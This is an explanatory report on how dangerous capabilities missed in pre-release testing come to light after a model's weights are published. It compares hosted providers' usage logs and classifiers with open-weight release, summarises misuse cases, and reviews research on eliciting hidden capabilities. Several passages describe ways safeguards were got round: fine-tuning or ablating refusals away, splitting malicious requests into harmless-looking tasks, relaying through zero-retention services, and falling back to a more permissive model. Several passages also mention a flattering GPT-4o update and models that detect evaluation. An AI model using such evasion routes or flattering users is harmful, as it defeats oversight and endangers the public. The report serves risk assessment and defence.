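# How missed dangerous capabilities are discovered after a model's weights are published

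## What developers stop seeing when weights are published

A large AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer adjusts these numbers until the model turns a user's input into a useful answer. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Developers differ in what they do with that file. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. Users reach these hosted models through an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the model runs on a server. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, among others, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from public sites such as Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several grades of access between these extremes, including hosted services that let users fine-tune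 a model (train it further on their own data) without holding the weights. Misuse becomes much harder to observe when the model runs on machines that the developer does not operate.

People often call models with published weights "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training data or training code. Outsiders can test these models as much as they like, but they usually can't check what data the models learned from.

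Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, but the tests can miss some. If the model is hosted, the provider has a second chance to catch them in its records of what users do. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that chance, but far more people can examine the model itself.

### Controls that end with publication

Because a hosted provider sits between the user and the model, it can keep usage logs of what users asked and what the model answered or did. It can also run classifiers, smaller programs that flag or block dangerous requests as they arrive, and decide who gets an account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of these controls fail once other people hold the weights. The table shows what changes.

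| Control | Hosted model | Copies of an open-weight model that others run |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The provider can record requests and answers | The developer receives nothing by default |
| Filters and classifiers | The provider runs them on all traffic | The developer can supply them, but users can switch them off |
| Identity checks and bans | The provider can refuse or close an account | A ban has no effect on a copy already downloaded |
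| Refusal training | It holds unless users get round it with prompts or a fine-tuning service | Users can also train it away directly |
| Updates and patches | One change reaches everyone | Each user decides whether to adopt the change |
| Withdrawal | The provider can stop the service | Download sites can remove the file, but existing copies keep working |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. A few months later, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way. Control of the server helped OpenAI fix the GPT-4o problem, but outsiders had identified it.

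Withdrawing a model still has some effect after its weights are published. Removing the file from the main download sites deters casual users, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Neither step prevents a determined user who already has a copy from using it.

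Open-weight developers do not dispute that they lose visibility when they publish weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. The first misuse risk it lists is that the developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

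### Missed, untested and known capabilities

A test for a dangerous capability can give a false negative, failing to detect a capability the model has. A missed capability is a dangerous capability that a model had at release but that earlier testing failed to detect.

Testing before release can be expected to miss some dangerous capabilities for ordinary reasons. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that developers mostly test in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. A further difficulty for open weights, Tse and colleagues note, is that standard tests, in which an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers,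 give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. How close a tester gets to that worst case depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training.

Further training makes it harder to say which abilities a model had at release. If someone fine-tunes a published model for an hour and it then gives competent help with an attack that it used to refuse or fumble, the ability was probably there already, and a tester could have found it in the same way. If someone instead trains the model at length on specialised material it had never seen, the modified copy may have an ability that the original lacked, and no test of the original as it stood would have shown it. There is no sharp line between these cases, and Casper and colleagues report that researchers lack even a common measure of how much tampering an attack involves. Some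 count training steps, others computing power or effort. One workable standard is whether the developer could have found the ability before release with the means that users predictably have.

If outsiders find a dangerous capability in a model whose developer published no relevant test results, they have found a gap in the developer's testing or reporting, but they have not shown that a test gave a wrong answer. They usually cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it without publishing the result. Developers have rarely reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, in which testers deliberately train the model towards harm. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had done so. At least one other company, Thinking Machines, has since reported such tests, for the Inkling models whose weights it published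 in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions that comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on weapons and hacking.

Developers know at release that some capabilities could be misused. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available for download, not that it was harmless. A later misuse of Inkling at that level would therefore involve an ability that the company had measured and accepted. Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model more widely through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

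Closed models also give a general indication of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An ability that is new to open-weight models may therefore already be known from a closed one, but the tests of a particular open-weight model may still have missed it.

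An incident alone rarely shows whether the developer missed a capability or knew about it and judged it acceptable. To find out, someone has to compare the incident with what the developer tested and reported before release. The difference matters because better tests would help only with missed capabilities.

### From capability to response

Several things have to happen before anyone corrects a missed capability:

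1. The capability exists in the published model.
2. Someone uses it. This may be a criminal, a curious hobbyist or a researcher running a test.
3. Someone other than a malicious user notices.
4. Someone traces the event to the model. This step is attribution.
5. Someone reports it to people who can act, or to the public.
6. Someone responds, by changing the model, warning those at risk or strengthening defences elsewhere.

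Discovery can fail at any step. A fraud victim may notice the fraud but never learn that a model was involved. A researcher who finds the capability in a test can avoid most of the difficulty of identifying the model, because the researcher chose it.

Usage logs help most with detecting misuse and attributing it. A provider that scans its logs can notice an attack before any victim does. Each entry connects an output with a model, an account and a time, which makes the output much easier to attribute. A provider that learns of a new kind of misuse can also search whatever logs it has kept for earlier instances. Reports of hackers and fraudsters whom providers caught through their logs are among the best evidence about hosted models. The logs may still not show whether the model's help worked, because the result often lies outside the conversation.

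When someone runs a model privately, victims, investigators and researchers have to notice misuse and work out from forensic evidence which model was used. Text or code found after an attack may not identify the model that produced it. Hosted providers can add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, as the model generates output, but someone running their own copy can skip that step. Other methods mark the weights themselves or use them to infer which earlier model a model was derived from. These methods require access to the suspect model, which investigators may not have. The UK AI Security Institute compares such methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though offenders can evade it with some effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models and their actions among its priorities for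 research on open weights.

Logs help less with reporting, because a provider may know about an incident and keep it private. Participants in the workshops behind the study by Rao and colleagues complained that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents. They also observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This is a weakness for both hosted and open-weight models, but monitoring open-weight models relies more on the public record. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises an updated risk report when a model has been part of a major incident or moves from closed to open release. Meta will know when it changes how a model is released, but it will usually need someone else to tell it about an incident on another person's computer.

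A developer's response to a discovered problem depends more on control over the model than on information. A hosted provider can patch the model and use its logs to check whether the patch worked. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but has to rely on people switching to it.

### Who still sees part of the use

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish three places where an open-weight model can run: the user's own hardware, rented general-purpose cloud machines, and the servers of a company that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer does not observe use in any of them. A specialised host knows which models its customers are calling, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. A general cloud company rents out computers and may not know that a model is running on them.

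Many developers also host their own open-weight models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's full weights were on Hugging Face and that customers could also fine-tune the model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' own platform. Thinking Machines says the provider of such a service can monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The company can't do any of this for copies downloaded from Hugging Face, so it can see how customers use Inkling on Tinker but not how people use those copies.

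Rao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information, and they note that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent these parties from sharing logs. Nobody automatically combines what each party knows. Even with a closed model, when another company builds a product on it, the provider may see the requests but know little about what the product does with the answers.

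The visible part of open-weight use is also unlikely to be representative. Users with something to hide have a reason to avoid any host that keeps logs. But running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware and substantial skill, which pushes many ordinary users towards a host. Well-resourced attackers, whom Tse and colleagues consider the main concern for the largest models, are best able to do without one. Researchers have tried to estimate how much use is hidden from downloads and other traces, but download counts don't show what anyone did with the model.

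### What outside access adds

Despite these losses, publishing weights also helps discovery, because anyone with the skill and computing power can test the model without the developer's permission. They can remove its refusals, train it further, attach tools and inspect its internal activity, all of which a company hosting the model may forbid or make impractical. Thinking Machines credits direct study of open weights with showing how shallow refusal training is. For example, researchers found that they could disable refusals by removing a single direction in a model's internal activity.

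Developers can't undo the release of a model's weights, even a bad one, so the model also remains available for study. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire their models, which prevents others from repeating earlier experiments. With an open-weight model, a researcher can return two years later with a better elicitation method and test the same model again.

Usage logs record what people asked a model to do, which may not reveal everything it can do. Intensive testing by outsiders could uncover a capability that no user of a hosted model would come across, and could do so before anyone is harmed. It is therefore not obvious that publishing weights slows discovery overall.

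Wider access helps uncover dangerous capabilities only if people test the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that wider access makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely but does not guarantee it. Testing costs money, and tests that involve further training cost more. Download sites also host thousands of derivative models, and Casper and colleagues list testing at that scale as one of the field's unsolved problems.

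## What usage logs reveal about hosted models

Providers of hosted models have published enough about their usage logs to show roughly what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Anthropic has described its methods in the most detail, and OpenAI also reports on the accounts it bans. Their cases provide plenty of evidence about how people misuse models, but much less about dangerous capabilities that earlier testing missed.

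### How providers search conversations

Providers routinely monitor usage with classifiers trained on examples of specific harms, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. These classifiers are fast enough to check all traffic, but they catch only the kinds of harm that the provider listed in advance.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to cluster millions of conversations without people having to read them. Anthropic's model Claude writes a short description of some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm uses these to sort the descriptions into groups. Claude then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it. The system arranges the groups into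 broader and narrower categories, which analysts can browse on a map. An analyst looking through the "writing" category might find a large group of formulaic articles written for search engines without having searched for it.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics. It matched 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

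When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, it discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts and removes any summary that contains private information. For safety work it switches both protections off, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts behind it. The company found a network of automated accounts this way, which were generating keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the same request kept coming from many accounts.

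In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It did not expect to foresee every risk, so it also ran Clio after the release. Its staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not name any dangerous ability found this way. The abuse they describe is mostly spam, sexual role-play, political campaigning and unauthorised resale of access.

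Clustering can also expose weaknesses in the classifiers. The researchers had Claude rate how worrying each conversation in a random sample was, then compared those ratings with the classifiers' flags in each cluster. The ratings and flags mostly agreed, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The model may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

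Anthropic (2026) has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and tried opening it to outsiders. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to catch the mistake. The three groups studied working habits, users' feelings and productivity, not dangerous capabilities, but some of their categories contained breaches of Anthropic's rules, which the company passed to its safety staff.

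### Misuse that Anthropic found

The campaign that Anthropic's analysts rated most dangerous in the year to March 2026 was an espionage operation that the company disclosed in November 2025. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic learned that the attackers had connected Claude Code, its programming agent, to freely available hacking tools. Claude ran the commands, interpreted the results and decided what to do next. The paper does not give dates for the start of the campaign or for when Anthropic noticed it.

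The attackers used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, but dozens of less dangerous users had a similar range. This campaign was different because the model linked many stages of the attack on its own. A test that scored one technique at a time could have missed this ability, although Guru and colleagues do not compare the attack with Claude's pre-release test results. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cover the techniques that the riskiest users favour, and is developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous action.

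The same analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysts scored each account on the threat its user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

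Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a small freelance team in Russia that built software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began using Claude Code for the project in mid-May. Anthropic does not say which day it noticed, but it must have acted within about three and a half months, because the report's coverage ends in August. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. Its sessions showed that it had moved beyond simulation and was loading code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic banned the accounts, and it has recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

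In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had been using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. The plans included introducing mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

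Anthropic judged from the logs that those models had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, which matched its earlier assessment of their abilities. It banned the user and used the findings in its safeguards. It does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

Logs did not guarantee quick discovery in these cases. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys (the credentials that let a customer's software call the model) to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project. It could then use its own records to study how the operation worked.

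Usage logs occasionally show what happened away from the computer. A group in northern Yemen was using Claude to develop missile guidance software when it test-fired a rocket. Within hours, its members asked Claude to help them work out why the test had failed. Anthropic would probably not have known about the failure if they had analysed it with a model on their own machines.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and bioweapons

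On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers dangerously accurate (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company told the Journal that it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

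The number of people who received dangerous help is unknown. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (Lee Won-ji, 2026), a South Korean summary of the Journal's report, notes that some users got more detailed answers than others. One user talked about harming family members, but nobody has confirmed whether the users were preparing attacks or testing the chatbot.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after release, yet OpenAI lowered the risk rating that autumn. It appears that OpenAI already knew about the capability, and that the discovery after release was that the safeguards did not reliably contain it. The recorded conversations also gave experts real answers to assess,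 which they could not have had from someone running a model at home.

The public learned of this about a year after the queries began, when current and former employees of AI companies and outside specialists spoke to a newspaper. OpenAI had learned of it much earlier.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but the role of logs in that decision is less obvious. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with finding the problem and do not separate what users noticed from what OpenAI saw in its own data, so the episode is weak evidence for the value of logs.

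OpenAI had the conversations, but a classifier for weapons or hacking would not be designed to flag a flattering answer, and the person who received it might well be pleased. People who knew the previous version could notice the change in manner just by talking to the new one, as they could have with an open-weight model.

### From logs to new tests

A provider can use what it finds in its logs to design tests for the next model. Alongside its 2026 threat report, for example, Anthropic published new tests of whether models can help locate people from fragments of information or engineer drones to strike a moving target. The report describes users attempting closely related work. The company found that models were improving steadily on the simulated tasks in these tests.

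Providers can also use real conversations to build tests. *Clio*, an online summary of how Anthropic used the tool to assess Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of which tasks the model preferred. Groups of real conversations informed 3,170 of the test's 3,600 tasks. That test concerned the model's welfare, but a provider could use the same method to build tests for dangerous capabilities that resemble what people ask.

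Providers can also use logs to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs in real use. Suppose a provider checks a random sample of one million conversations and finds 20 in which the model gave usable instructions for making a poison. The rate is about one in 50,000, so a test with 1,000 typical prompts would almost certainly have missed the behaviour. The provider would then know to use many more prompts, or prompts aimed more directly at the problem.

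The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how the conversations are checked. If every conversation in the role-play group had broken the rules, classifiers that flagged 31% of them would have put the rate at less than a third of its true value. Clio is a poor substitute for classifiers in detecting very rare events, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it could miss a single case of extreme misuse.

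Searches of stored conversations can be broad. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

### What the logs leave out

A provider cannot search conversations that it has agreed not to keep. Anthropic excludes business customers with zero-data-retention agreements from Clio. These agreements also attract people who want to hide what they are doing. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a zero-retention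 service to conceal what its customers were asking.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer also built a fallback that sent sensitive biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model. The developer had presented the fallback as a way to deal with needless refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

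Privacy protections limit what analysts can see even when a provider keeps the conversations. Anthropic excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers from the three outside studies, so those studies don't cover most business use. Discarding small groups of conversations protects individuals, but it can also remove evidence of rare kinds of misuse. Summaries don't fully protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from the kind of summaries Clio produces.

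Some dangerous work gets through classifiers because the provider has chosen to allow it. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude to design or modify toxins, in projects with largely medical aims and state support. Its biological classifier allowed most of the work because the company had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons of mass harm. The same research could lead to new painkillers or new poisons, and a classifier cannot reliably identify the user's aim from a technical question.

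Users can also make each request look harmless. An Iranian actor spread work on spyware across free accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into small web-development tasks. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team showed only ordinary freelance work. When someone uses a stolen API key, the logs point to the key's rightful owner.

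Many operations appear only partly in any one provider's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that attackers may switch between models at different points in their work. Some of those models run locally, where no provider can monitor them. A consultant apparently working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from getting more help with the software but did not affect the system already in use.

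Finally, outsiders see only the findings that companies decide to release. Anthropic describes the cases in its threat report as the most notable and novel, not as typical, and its analysts chose the 832 hacking accounts because they had enough detail about them. Neither collection can show how common misuse is. In the outside studies of Claude, Anthropic altered or withheld categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These were less than 5% of the categories in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed.

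Anthropic believed that, before its September 2026 report, no private company had publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing the company's own products to develop biological weapons. By the time of the report, OpenAI had known about suspicious ChatGPT queries for about a year.

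## Experiments on what testing before release can miss

Without usage logs, an open-weight developer depends more on its tests before release, and those give only a lower bound on what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that anyone with better software or more computing power may get more out of the model than the tests showed.

Repeated attempts can be enough to exceed the capability found in testing before release. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who gives it ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it succeed, while a user who gives it 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance. The user also has to recognise the success, which is usually easy in hacking, because an attack either works or doesn't, but may be much harder with a biological protocol.

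*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out that a model had a given harmful capability. Several groups have tried to measure how far a model's abilities can exceed its first test scores.

### Cheap improvements after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to quantify these gains, based on a review of techniques applied to a model after its initial training. Because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a reading test aren't comparable, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If the original training took an amount of computation C, and a model without the technique would need C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C.

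For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a fairly small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. With these tools, it beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20. The table gives one example of each type of technique in the review.

| Type of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost compared with before |
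|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Agent software | A program that lets the model plan, act and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
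| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many more organisations could afford to improve a leading model than the few that could afford to train one.

Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the measure to cases where the gain depends on the amount of training computation, so a figure from a small model in 2023 may not hold for a large one now. The review is good evidence that large, cheap gains were common,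 but a developer can't use it to estimate how much more dangerous a particular model might become.

### Longer runs

The easiest way to improve a finished model's results is to let it work for longer. Testers usually limit the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to keep costs down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised those limits for hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

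Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. This makes it hard to know when to stop testing, because each further gain requires doubling the budget again, but the larger budget may still be well within an attacker's means.

Larger token budgets also raise estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, that length rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens.

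Extra computation helps much less with some other tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with computation budgets far above the usual ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on the research-level problems of FrontierMath and by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but by less than half a point on medical conversations and on one of the two software engineering benchmarks. On hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when their runs ended at 50 million tokens.

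Models also differ in how well they use the extra time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. AISI and Irregular likewise found that older models gained less than newer ones.

McFadyen and colleagues tested only closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their results are indirect evidence about open-weight models. But AISI limited attempts to 2.5 million tokens in the tests that placed the open-weight GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models on narrow hacking tasks. If GLM-5.2 benefits as much from longer runs as recent closed models do, its score understates what it can do.

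### Better agent software

Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and selects its next input. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. When different teams ran the same model with different agent software, the gap between its best and worst scores was typically about 16 percentage points, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was nearly 30. Some of this variation is noise, since repeat entries with the same model and software typically differed by about five points.

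Gundlach, Brown and colleagues updated part of the 2023 review with data on 18 models and eight benchmarks. In the strongest cases, changing the agent software gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Software that helped one model sometimes made another worse, so a developer can't assume that the best setup for its previous model is also best for its new one.

Several comparisons in 2026 tested whether good agent software could make up for a weaker open-weight model in the search for software bugs. Niels Provos, a security engineer, built a workflow that divides the search among specialised agents. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes using it with Claude models, then replacing them with the open-weight GLM 5.1 and changing nothing else. GLM 5.1 found a previously unreported flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years.

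GLM 5.1 needed more steps than the Claude models. Its five runs averaged 27 million tokens each, compared with roughly 10 million for Claude, but each run cost about the same as a $30 Claude Sonnet run. A smaller open-weight model couldn't run the workflow. Provos used a stronger Claude model to assess how serious the flaw was. He ran GLM 5.1 on Z.AI's servers, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could do the same on an ordinary workstation.

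Iozzo also found, in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, but that good agent software closed most of the difference. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a small Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as large cloud models on two applications, though only with suitable software around it. The number of findings is weak evidence of how many were real or serious.

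Companies that sell security tools have published comparisons too. In June 2026, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* tested how well models find flaws that let one user reach another's data. Its score combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. The open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 39% with only a prompt, ahead of Claude Code at 32%, while Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* ran eight models in the same agent software on one codebase. DeepSeek V4 found eight of 15 known flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 found six, possibly because Claude's safeguards interfered. Both companies have an interest in showing that the software around a model matters, and Hacktron's single codebase is a very small sample.

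Other measurements found little benefit from changing the software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither of these commercial coding agents was clearly better than METR's usual, simpler software at letting a model complete longer tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of software changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but success rates by no more than eight percentage points.

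These results may be consistent if general-purpose coding agents are now about equally good and most of the remaining gains come from software built for one kind of task. A developer that tests with a standard agent could then measure general coding ability fairly but still underestimate how well the model finds vulnerabilities. The developer also can't test with software that doesn't exist yet. Provos made his framework open source, so people can try it with open-weight models released long before it.

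### Further training for a few hours

Users of an open-weight model can change its weights, as well as run it for longer or with better software. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much someone could improve a hacking agent with very little computing power. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and limited themselves to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

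Within that budget, they compared five ways of improving the agent:

- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its own prompts
- having it revise the agent's workflow
- training it on its own successful solutions

The model could not learn from a stronger model or outside information, so any gain had to come from what it could already do and from feedback on whether it had succeeded. Its performance on a set of hacking challenges rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point.

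The final test had only 36 challenges, all from a competition for high school students, so the result shows how much a fixed test can leave out but not that a cheap model can hack at a professional level. Wei and colleagues also looked at earlier assessments, including those OpenAI and Anthropic had published for their own models. Most allowed repeated attempts, but none included self-training or had the model refine its prompts or workflow.

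### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a much more expensive version of this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to make one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking. They did not release either version.

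The researchers mainly tested whether the modified models would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 as a reference because OpenAI had already judged it to be below that level. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

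For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of which OpenAI had developed with experts. The model's scores rose substantially on many tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Most of the improvement came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing to answer.

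The extra training did much less for hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from security competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose slightly, but the gain could have been chance. In simulated networks, where a model has to link many steps into an attack, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Other methods of improving the results added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching a private copy of some software, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

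OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Wallace and colleagues say the study contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The study is much stronger evidence than a test of how often the released model refuses, because it measured what the model could do with its refusals removed. But it could not establish the upper limit of the model's capabilities, because the training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the agent software was basic. Many of the hacking failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, which better software might reduce. Wallace and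 colleagues acknowledge the limits of both the training data and the agent software. They also left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far from High capability there.

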